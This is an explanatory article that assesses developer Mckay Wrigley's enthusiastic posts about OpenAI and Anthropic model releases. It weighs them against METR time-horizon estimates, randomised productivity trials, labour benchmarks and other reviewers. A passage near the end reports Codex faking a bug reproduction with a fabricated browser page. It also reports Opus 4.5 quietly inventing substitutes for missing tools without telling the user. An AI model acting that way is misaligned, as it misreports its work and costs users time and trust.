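# Mckay Wrigley's reactions to frontier model releases from OpenAI and Anthropic

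## Who Mckay Wrigley is and how the posts can be judged

Mckay Wrigley is a software developer who teaches people to build software with AI. Wrigley founded Takeoff AI, which sells online courses on the subject, and also makes demonstration videos and open-source tools. Wrigley is more widely known for posts on X about new models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Many of the posts give first impressions of a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time) within hours to a couple of weeks of its release. The posts are enthusiastic, and other writers often quote them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who compiles reactions to new models, called Wrigley a "professional impressed person" in *o1 turns pro*, adding that Wrigley is also a coder.

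### Work and incentives

Wrigley's coding experience is easy to confirm. Wrigley's open-source Chatbot UI is a chat program similar to ChatGPT that people can run on their own computers. The setup instructions on the *Chatbot UI* page of Vercel, a web-hosting company, cover a full web application with a database, user accounts and connections to both OpenAI's models and smaller ones that run locally. SourcePulse's *chatbot-ui* page lists 32,299 stars for the project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Developers use stars like bookmarks, so the number measures attention more than quality. Still, Wrigley has built and maintained software that other people use, and draws on that experience when calling a model good at programming.

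Wrigley also sells courses, which become more appealing as the models improve. His course on Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, had 1,056 people by August 2024. A third-party directory entry, *jointakeoff.com* (2025), lists courses on Cursor and Claude Code, a paid plan from $25 a month and a community of "over 20,000 builders". The community figure is probably a count of sign-ups, since the same entry estimates only about 4,200 visits a month to the site in autumn 2025.

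So Wrigley has a commercial reason to believe and say that models are improving fast and that learning to use them is worthwhile. The incentive to favour any one company is weaker, because Cursor runs models from several firms. But Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, and praising it helps to sell a course about it.

Wrigley also has a reason to be critical, because a teacher who recommends a poor tool hears about it from students, and the posts do contain complaints. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 as the "best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use", a line that the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted that day in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Computer use means operating a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. In *My Thoughts on Claude Opus 4.5*, Wrigley praised the model at length but called computer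 use "still not ready for production". Both statements can be true, since the best model may still not be good enough, but the criticism shows that Wrigley was not just repeating the launch material.

In a review of GPT-5 in August 2025, Wrigley wrote that nobody had ever paid for a promotion. Outsiders cannot check this, and even unpaid reviewers have some reason to be kind if they want early access to the next model. The reviewer in Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, who disclosed being an "early-access partner of OpenAI", judged GPT-5 the closest thing yet to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Reviews in the first 24 hours were mixed overall, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025).

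### What survives of the posts

Wrigley published the posts on X, which shows visitors without an account only a fraction of what a user has written. Many are readable only through Thread Reader, a service that combines a chain of posts into a single page when a reader requests it. It has only some of Wrigley's threads and no single posts, and its copies can be incomplete. Its page for the Opus 4.5 review lacks sections on Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK that appear in Wrigley's own copy on the newsletter site Substack.

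Other posts survive as quotations in roundups such as Mowshowitz's, but the quotations can be lost too. Some text copies of *o1 Turns Pro* include the commentary without the posts it discusses, so no post follows the line "Here's one I didn't expect". The copy in the writer Gwern's archive preserves quoted posts.

The readable posts run from March 2024 to 6 December 2025, with gaps. None covers Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released together on 22 May 2025. Wrigley may well have discussed them in single posts or on video, so the gap doesn't show whether or how he reacted to them.

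The selection is probably slanted, because people are more likely to save and quote a post that calls a model astonishing than one that calls it dull. Wrigley's full output could therefore be less enthusiastic than the posts that remain. Nobody can work out from these posts how often Wrigley's judgments turned out right, because the total number of judgments is unknown.

### The releases and the posts

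Seven releases or announcements matter here. Several of the OpenAI models are reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering.

| Model | Release | What it was | When Wrigley's post came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | Anthropic model that became a favourite for programming | Exact interval uncertain |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's first public reasoning model, in early form | Exact interval uncertain |
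| o1 pro | 5 December 2024 | A mode of the finished o1 with more computation, for subscribers paying $200 a month | Within days |
| o3 | Announced 20 December 2024, released 16 April 2025 | OpenAI's next reasoning model | On the announcement, before release |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | A version of o3 that works on each answer for longer | Within a week |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | OpenAI's new main model for ChatGPT | The same month |
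| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Anthropic's top model for coding and agents | After about two weeks of use |

*Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (Interconnects, 2025) gives the release dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, and OpenAI (2025) gives those for o3 and o3-pro. Wrigley's post on o3-pro is undated, but Mowshowitz quotes it in *O3 Turns Pro* (2025), a roundup that readers were already discussing on 17 June.

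When Wrigley posted about o3 in December 2024, OpenAI had shown test results but the public could not yet use the model, so the post, unlike the others, was a reaction to OpenAI's figures. The o1 entries cover two rather different products, o1-preview and the finished o1. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, complained that o1-preview took a long time over every question, however easy. The finished o1 could be up to 50 or 60% faster on questions that needed little thought, and it could accept images.

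Two weeks with Opus 4.5 is a long trial for posts like these, but it is not much time for ranking the model against its competitors. Willison noted that Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had both come out within the week before it, so in early December nobody without early access had used any of the three for even a month.

### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Willison, in *268 posts tagged “coding-agents”*, describes a coding agent as a system in which a language model writes code that is then "compiled, executed, tested or otherwise exercised by tools in a loop". The result of each run goes back to the model, which tries again. With an ordinary chatbot, the user has to run and fix the code.

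The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, files and instructions. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for programming, and the Claude Agent SDK is a kit for building other kinds of agents. Wrigley writes that an agent's harness "matters almost as much as its model".

If that is right, most claims about models are harder to judge, because models and their harnesses tend to change together. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced the model alongside updates to Claude Code and the company's developer platform. A programmer who switched that week and found the work going better could not tell from experience alone which change had helped. A strong model can also look less useful than it is because it lacks a harness. At launch, o1 pro had no connection to a code editor or a web browser, and in *o1 turns pro* Mowshowitz expected either one to make "a huge practical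 difference".

### Three kinds of claim

Wrigley's posts contain three kinds of claims, and a single sentence can include all three, as in this invented example: "This model finally lets me hand over a whole feature and walk away, it did two days of work in an hour and beat every rival, and by next summer a team of three will ship what takes thirty today."

The part about handing over a feature and walking away is an unlock claim, a claim that a new model can reliably do a kind of work that earlier models could not. Confirming it requires giving the same tasks to the older models, ideally in the same harness, and seeing them fail where the new one succeeds. The claim is wrong if the older models could already do the work, or if the new one succeeds only occasionally.

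"Reliably" is the most important word. If a model gets a task right 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Such a model will probably impress someone who tries the task once, but not someone who depends on it every day. OpenAI tested o3-pro in a similar way, counting a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts.

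An unlock should also remain useful after its demonstration. Willison quotes a November 2026 example from Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. AI agents had converted 185,000 lines of curl's code into 340,000 lines of another programming language, Rust. In the little more than three weeks this took, curl's own developers fixed some 200 bugs, and none of the rewrites has those fixes. The agents could produce a translation, but it takes longer to find out whether anyone can keep it up to date and rely on it, so a post from the first two weeks cannot cover that.

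"Two days of work in an hour" and "beat every rival" are performance claims, either that a model saved a stated amount of time or that it did better than named competitors. A claim about time saved needs a baseline, and a developer's guess at how long the job would have taken by hand is a weak one. The time counted for the model should include writing the prompt, waiting, and checking and repairing the result. The best evidence comes from randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without the model, since people otherwise pick the tasks that suit it. If the saving disappears under that test, the claim doesn't hold in general, even if it was true on one occasion.

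Claims about how many hours a model can work can also be ambiguous. When Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 could "work continuously for several hours", the policy researcher Miles Brundage asked what this meant, in a post that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Claude 4 You*. The model might run for hours, do work that takes a person hours, or produce as much text as a person would in that time. Only the second measures what the model can accomplish, and Mowshowitz objected that nobody should give a model credit for being slow. Researchers avoid this ambiguity by using a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

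Judging whether a model has beaten its rivals requires the same tasks, comparable harnesses and some attention to price. OpenAI later charged developers $600 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for text) of o1-pro's output, according to Willison's *29 posts tagged “o1”*. Anthropic charged $25 for Opus 4.5. A model that performs slightly better but costs 24 times as much may not be the better choice for most users.

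Personal reports can still be useful when benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare models, are available. In *o1 turns pro*, Mowshowitz told readers that they could mostly ignore the scores and should ask what practical boost they got, which is what a good hands-on post describes. But such reports vary so much that one can give a poor idea of the rest. Among the early reactions to the Claude 4 models that he gathered in *Claude 4 You*, one user had finished in an evening several tricky tasks that had looked like days of work. Another reported that Sonnet 4 was wrong about all four of the problems it had pointed out, and a third put the improvement inside Cursor at about 20%.

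The line about next summer is a forecast, so people can check it only after the release. Unlike many forecasts, it has a date, but it lacks a measure and doesn't specify which teams it covers or what they would ship. With a figure attached, such as the median headcount of new software companies, it could be clearly right or wrong. Even then, the result would be weak evidence about the model that prompted the forecast, because teams might shrink for another reason, such as investors having stopped funding large ones.

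## Claims that a model opened a new way of working

Wrigley's surviving posts contain three major claims that a model opened a new way of working. In August 2024, Wrigley called Cursor running Claude 3.5 Sonnet "a legit technical cofounder". When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, Wrigley wrote that programming with agents was about to have its "ChatGPT moment". On 6 December 2025, Wrigley wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 was to agents what GPT-4 had been to chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been to code.

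None of these phrases includes a success rate or names a task that older models failed, so readers can test them only against what other people measured or kept using.

### Cursor and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In a start-up, the technical cofounder is the founder who can build the product. Calling a code editor a technical cofounder suggests that someone with an idea but little programming skill can do without a human one.

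The model was better at code than the one before it. Alex Albert of Anthropic reported at its launch that it passed 64% of an internal test on pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), against 38% for Claude 3 Opus. On a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chat answers, it started slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 1,271 points to 1,287. But votes on short answers are weak evidence of whether a model can navigate an existing program, which is what Cursor's users needed.

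Programmers still treat Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a landmark. In December 2024 Mowshowitz wrote in *o1 turns pro* that o1 made him excited to code again, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. In *Vibe Check* (2025), the staff of Every, a newsletter company that also builds software, wrote that no coding model had made them as enthusiastic as Opus 4.5 since June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet "obviously significantly more capable than GPT-4". It complains that METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI models, gives the two models overlapping error margins. The case for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore based more on programmers' experience than on measurement.

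Wrigley was right that this model in this editor changed the way many people wrote software, but calling the model a cofounder was a large exaggeration. A cofounder works for years and helps to decide what to build. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the 50% time horizon of the model's successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, so even the later model failed about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

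### o1-preview and the "ChatGPT moment"

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought language models to the general public within weeks. A "ChatGPT moment" for coding agents would be when large numbers of people suddenly started using them and found that they worked.

Devin, an agent that Cognition sells as an AI software engineer, had already been called the "ChatGPT moment" for agents in March 2024. Six months later, Cognition described one of its own tests, in which Devin had to build a dashboard from a live data feed. Cognition rated the task as medium difficulty, but Devin failed it most of the time, and few people would hand their work to an agent that fails so often.

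Agents could not have had their moment in March and still been about to have it in September. A reader who sees the phrase a second time learns that the latest product is the most impressive so far, which is true of most major releases. The phrase would be more useful with an explanation of what the previous product lacked and whether the new one provided it.

OpenAI gave Cognition early access to o1-preview. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024) reports that scores on its internal benchmark rose significantly after it replaced GPT-4o with the o1 models in parts of a simplified Devin. In one task, Devin had to analyse the mood of a post on X using two software libraries, and Cognition had arranged for an error to appear along the way. The error message mentioned only a package called emoji. The fix was to install an older version of that package, but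 the explanation was on the web page of a different library. Devin often went wrong here with GPT-4o, but with o1-preview it consistently looked the problem up and found the answer.

Diagnosing faults from misleading messages is a large part of programming, so this was evidence for Wrigley's view. But Cognition also found that o1-preview was several times slower than OpenAI's earlier models and less consistent at following very detailed instructions. The customer version of Devin did not yet include o1-preview. Cognition was also OpenAI's partner for the release, which gave it some reason to judge the model generously.

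People outside the partnership were divided. The Decoder's *Users share initial reactions to OpenAI's new "o1" AI model* describes how the developer Ammaar Reshi used o1-preview with Cursor to make a working iPhone weather app in under ten minutes. It also reports that the model, after 18 seconds of thought, wrongly included Mississippi in a list of states containing the letter "a". Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI, found the model better at planning but no better at writing, and called it "a signal of where things are heading".

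Three months later, Mowshowitz wrote in *o1 turns pro* that he, "like many others", had concluded that o1-preview "wasn't worth using in most cases". One developer quoted there had kept using Claude largely because o1-preview was slow. Slowness matters more in an agent than in a chatbot because an agent may call the model dozens of times during a task.

o1-preview was not the breakthrough, although reasoning models later powered the coding agents that people adopted. METR estimates a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o and about two hours for the reasoning model o3. Those models also differed in other ways, but reasoning was the main feature OpenAI advertised.

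Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put the turning point much later. In a February 2026 post that Willison quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By that account, Wrigley was right about the kind of model but about 15 months early. That is too long to count as "about to" in a field where companies release new models every few months, and a reader who reorganised a team around agents in September 2024 would have had a frustrating year.

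### Opus 4.5 and the November 2025 inflection

Wrigley credits others with comparing Opus 4.5 to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kieran Klaassen of Every made the comparison on launch day, 12 days before Wrigley's review. He called the two earlier models releases "you always remember" and put Opus 4.5 beside them.

Every's version was also more specific about what had changed. Its reviewers said that Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could each build a simple first version of an app from one prompt, but that the code became contradictory and the bugs endless as they kept adding to it. They had not yet found that limit with Opus 4.5. Klaassen ran 11 projects in about six hours and none went off course. This counts as a claim that a model opened a new way of working because the reviewers identified where the older models failed, although they had used Opus 4.5 for only a few days.

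Willison had a different experience over the same weekend. With early access, he used Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to prepare a release of sqlite-utils, his database toolkit. The model did most of the work on changes to 39 files in two days. When his access ran out on Sunday evening, with some of the job unfinished, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace". He concluded only that he couldn't tell the models apart on these tasks, not that they were equally good. He asked AI companies to publish prompts that failed on the old model and succeeded on the new one. Such prompts are the evidence needed to support a claim that a model opened a new way of working.

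Six weeks later, Willison had adopted a view close to Wrigley's. On 4 January 2026 he wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 felt like an inflection point, at which models got "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". He dated both releases to November, though GPT-5.2 came out in December. In *November Inflection*, published in May, the software author Martin Fowler (2026) also called November an important point and gave most of the credit to Opus 4.5 combined with Claude Code. Fowler quotes Willison's sentence and repeats the wrong date for GPT-5.2, so his account is not fully independent of Willison's.

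Other accounts are more convincing because they come from people who had been hard to impress. Willison quotes Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents, who found Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than models from a few months earlier. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, had checked on AI coding repeatedly over two years and thought it "garbage" each time. In January 2026 he built a lighting-design app with Claude Code in a few days, for an audience of three people. Willison collected these posts under the tag "november-2025-inflection", so they tend to agree, and people who noticed no change had less reason to write about it.

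The timing has other explanations. Fowler points out that the Christmas break gave busy programmers a couple of weeks to try the new tools. OpenAI's coding models and Claude Code improved in the same weeks, so some people may have credited Opus 4.5 with those improvements too.

Willison's two opinions can both be right. People can't tell that a new model is better from tasks the older one could already do. They see the difference only when they try harder tasks, which takes longer than a weekend. Wrigley's two weeks gave him more time to do that. The later accounts support the claim that coding agents became much more useful around the end of 2025, with Opus 4.5 as one of the main reasons. They give less support to the idea that Opus 4.5 was solely responsible, and they are nearly all about programming, whereas Wrigley's comparison was about agents in general.

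### How reliable Opus 4.5 was

METR's figures are the nearest thing to a test of the word "reliably". METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, for which it has measured or estimated how long a skilled person needs. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, it then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

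where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In December 2025 METR estimated h, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, at 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, the longest it had published. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* also gives the length for 80% success, which was only 27 minutes, slightly below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two figures imply a slope β of about 0.58. On that curve, Opus 4.5 would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks, which is remarkable for software working alone but means that more than a quarter of hour-long jobs would fail.

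These numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval around the first estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026 METR added more long tasks and raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, and in March it corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by varying amounts. The 27-minute figure is probably too low. METR found that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. When it recalculated the next model's horizons as if that model, Opus 4.6, had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

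Failures also tend to cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An experienced user can learn to avoid some of the tasks a model always fails, and so get a higher success rate than the average. This may not be enough for work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. One of the main time-horizon researchers, writing for METR (2026), estimated that some such tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile.

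Whether Opus 4.5 looks like a jump or another step in a steady climb depends on the testing software. METR ran it and Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks with two different sets of software. From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 122 minutes to 289 with the older software, a factor of 2.4, and from 164 to 270 with the newer one, a factor of 1.6. METR found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, a rate that would bring a factor of about 1.55 over the eight weeks between the two releases. The newer software therefore puts Opus 4.5 almost exactly on the trend, which fits Willison's picture of steady progress eventually crossing a line.

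The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Its *Claude Opus 4.5* reports a similarly modest lead over the previous model, Sonnet 4.5, with 152 points against 148. Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models at release and 61st of 240 about a year later, when the best score was 173.

Results outside software were much weaker. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gave agents real freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including 3D models, architectural plans, videos and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, half of the 240 projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Trained reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in October 2025 met that standard on 2.5% of all the projects.

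| Model or agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.08% |
| Manus, best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The score for Opus 4.5 amounts to nine of 240 projects, compared with five for Sonnet 4.5. That is too few to call the model reliable, and it counts against reading Wrigley's comparison as a claim about agents for every kind of office work. It counts less against the claim about programming, because many of the projects involve graphics, sound or video. Wrigley had already excluded some of this work by saying that computer use was not ready for production. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on the screen.

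The later rise in the table is partly due to a stronger harness. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a separate critic agent that sent poor work back for revision. Opus 4.5 might have scored higher with the same help. Still, Fable 5 scored about four times as high less than a year later, so by this measure most of the progress towards general-purpose agents up to Fable 5 came after Opus 4.5, the model Wrigley compared to GPT-4.

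Success rates also don't measure how an agent behaves when it fails. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes asking OpenAI's Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it produced a video in which the feature worked before a certain change and broke after it. Luu tried the same steps by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser page to fake the bug. Codex was running GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so this isn't evidence about Opus 4.5, but Every saw a milder form of the fault in that model. When Opus 4.5 lacked a tool or couldn't connect to a service, it sometimes invented a substitute without mentioning the problem. Hiding an error can waste days of a user's time, compared with a few minutes if the agent stops and reports it.

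Luu later used agents more heavily, with extensive automatic testing to catch such mistakes. As of mid-2026, he still found that models wrote poor tests by default, so the user had to supply much of the skill that made the agents dependable.

He also measured how much luck affects a first impression. When he gave GPT-5.5 the same optimisation task many times, the typical variation between runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst average results among all the GPT models and settings he had compared. A single good run is therefore very weak evidence of which model is better. Max Bittker, whose start-up builds training environments for AI, told Luu that it is easy to be amazed by a new model and then discover that the old one had been running the whole time.

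## Claims that a model saves time or beats its rivals

Wrigley's most specific claims about speed and rank are about o1 pro. Within days of its release in December 2024, he gave four popular models a screenshot of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and asked each to write code that cloned it from a single prompt, with no corrections. He posted the results and invited readers to guess which was o1 pro's. In the same post, reproduced in *o1 turns pro*, he wrote that the model was "way better, and it's not close" on ordinary work.

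The comparison was fairer than many because every model got the same picture, but each model had only one try. If all four had been equally good, o1 pro would still have had a one in four chance of ranking first, and Luu's repeated runs show how much a single result can depend on luck. A screenshot also shows only how a page looks, so a clone made from one can't hold customers' accounts, carry out trades or keep out thieves, as a working exchange must.

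### The hours that o1 pro saved

After 48 hours with o1 pro, Wrigley said that a new workflow had doubled his output. He had been using Composer, a Cursor feature that edits several files at once, but now sent most of that work to o1 pro in ChatGPT and used Cursor and Claude Sonnet for small additions. Since o1 pro could not see his files, he had to supply the relevant code with each request and copy the answer back into his editor, which also takes time. Two days is also too short to find out how many bugs the new code contains.

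In another post, Wrigley described giving o1 pro six tasks. It thought for 5 minutes 25 seconds and changed 14 files, using 64,852 input tokens and 14,740 output tokens. He estimated that it had saved him two hours.

The token counts and thinking time were measured, but the two hours are a guess about how long the work would have taken otherwise. Wrigley didn't say how many other attempts had failed, how long he spent checking the 14 files, or how another model did on the same six tasks.

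Failed attempts can greatly reduce the time a model saves. If a success saves two hours after checking and a failure wastes half an hour, a model that succeeds 90% of the time saves an average of 1 hour 45 minutes per attempt, while one that succeeds 50% of the time saves 45 minutes. A user who posts only the successes would report a saving of two hours for both models.

Those two success rates come from Riley Goodside, an expert on prompting, who tried o1 pro the same week. He rarely found problems that o1 pro could solve but o1 could not. Mostly, tasks that worked half the time on o1 worked 90% of the time on o1 pro. If he was right, the extra computation was useful mainly because users had to retry less often, and a single demonstration can't show that.

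Other programmers in Mowshowitz's roundup disagreed about whether o1 pro beat its rivals. One said it had rewritten a painful file that no other model had come close to fixing, and another called the difference from Claude and Gemini "night and day". But a tester who compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred Sonnet's code because it was easier to maintain. A third view was that Sonnet wrote cleaner code while o1 avoided more of the subtle errors. Wrigley still used Sonnet for small changes, which fits that view better than his claim that the comparison wasn't close.

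### What the six tasks would have cost

Wrigley wrote that he would pay "a stupid sum of money" to use o1 pro through OpenAI's API, the service that lets developers connect a model to their own software and pay by the token. OpenAI granted the wish in March 2025. The price was $150 per million tokens of input and $600 per million of output, which Willison noted was ten times the price of o1. At those rates, the six tasks would have cost:

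- Input: 64,852 × $150 / 1,000,000 = $9.73
- Output: 14,740 × $600 / 1,000,000 = $8.84
- Total: $18.57

The real bill would have been higher if Wrigley counted only the text he could see. OpenAI also charges the output price for the hidden tokens a model generates while reasoning. When Willison asked o1-pro for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, 704 of the 1,552 output tokens were hidden reasoning, and the picture cost him 94 cents. Each 10,000 hidden tokens would have added $6 to Wrigley's bill, so about 31,000 would have doubled it.

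If o1 pro really saved two hours, $18.57 comes to about $9 for each hour saved, far less than most professional programmers earn. The $200 subscription was cheaper still for a heavy user, since 11 jobs of this size in a month would have cost more through the API. Whether o1 pro was worth the money therefore depends almost entirely on how accurate Wrigley's estimate of the time saved was.

### How well programmers judge their own speed

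Programmers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial run at METR. The researchers paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that they had already worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

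When AI was allowed, most participants in the trial used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial is relevant to Wrigley because he taught a course on Cursor and had called the editor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet a technical cofounder.

The researchers measured the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for the difficulty of the tasks. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Put another way, a job that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took about 119 with AI, and the developer remembered it as 80.

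Screen recordings suggest how people could miss this. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Some also said working with AI took less effort, which may have made tasks seem shorter.

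METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this time developers probably completed tasks faster with AI. The table converts the results into output per hour for comparison with Wrigley's claim to have doubled his. The ranges are confidence intervals.

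| Estimate | Change in time per task | Output per hour, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrigley on o1 pro, if "doubled" is relative to no AI | −50% | 2 times |
| First trial, developers' own belief | −20% | 1.25 times |
| First trial, measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 times (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 times (0.92 to 1.18) |

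The table favors Wrigley, because he was already using AI before o1 pro. If his new workflow doubled the output of his old one, it would have to be well over twice as fast as working by hand, unless the old one had been no help.

But the second trial probably understates the gains. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up.

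*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates how much this matters. The reanalysis starts from an average speed-up of 6%. Assumptions chosen to favour a large effect raise that to about 20%, which is still well short of a doubling.

Neither trial settles whether Wrigley saved two hours. The developers in the first trial worked on projects they knew very well, which had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Wrigley's demonstrations are mostly small new applications, and Becker and colleagues write that their results are consistent with large speed-ups on such work. One participant, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, kept large, open-ended new work out of the trial, though AI might have helped more with it. The participants also mainly used models other than o1 pro, and an average over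 16 people can hide a large gain by one of them.

The gap between what participants believed and what was measured matters more here than the slowdown. Wrigley's two hours came from the same kind of judgment that misled the participants, even though they had just done the work and had no course to sell. He might be better than they were at judging time saved, but there is no record of him testing himself. He could easily have done so by listing 20 tasks in advance, flipping a coin to decide whether to use the model for each, and timing them all.

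A later survey gives another reason to be careful with the word "saved". METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them when they otherwise wouldn't have bothered. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week hasn't saved a week if the dashboard wasn't worth that much time. Wrigley's figure of two hours saved is likewise too high if he would have skipped some of the six tasks without o1 pro.

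METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

Checking code can also use up the time saved in writing it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers produced code faster, but the companies' software output rose by less. After the companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A developer who works alone doesn't wait for a colleague's review, but must either check the code personally or leave it unchecked.

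### How a fair comparison between models works

Testing whether one model beats another requires a different experiment from testing whether AI saves time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment comparing two models. The researchers gave each participant eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

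This comparison doesn't show how fast the participants would have been without AI, and it covers only one task. Since other people did the same task with the other model, though, nobody had to guess how long it would have taken. Wrigley's Coinbase test also used a fixed task, but he didn't repeat it or measure the result.

### Whether Wrigley praises everything

Mowshowitz called Wrigley "always the most impressed person" when introducing the Coinbase post, and an "eternal optimist" in June 2025. If Wrigley really praised every model this much, his praise would not help anyone choose between them. Mowshowitz still took notice of the o1 pro post, remarking that it "does hit a bit different", apparently because Wrigley wrote that no earlier release had shocked him in the same way.

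His post on o3-pro six months later is a better test. It has plenty of praise, including the word "powerhouse", but it also lists the model's thinking times for his last four requests, which ranged from 19 to 26 minutes and averaged about 22 and a half. Wrigley concluded that o3-pro was too slow for everyday use and that people should save it for problems their usual model was struggling with. He also said it was not for "vibe coding", in which a user describes what they want and lets the AI write the code.

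Other testers largely agreed. Every's *o3-pro Vibe Check* (2025), written after about two weeks of use, called the model a "last resort". Every's staff rejected it for daily tasks, coding and writing, but liked it for research that involved a lot of material. When they asked for a 3D weather game from one prompt, Claude Opus 4 made a considerably more sophisticated one than o3-pro did. Mowshowitz found that waiting 15 minutes or more for an answer made him lose track of his own work.

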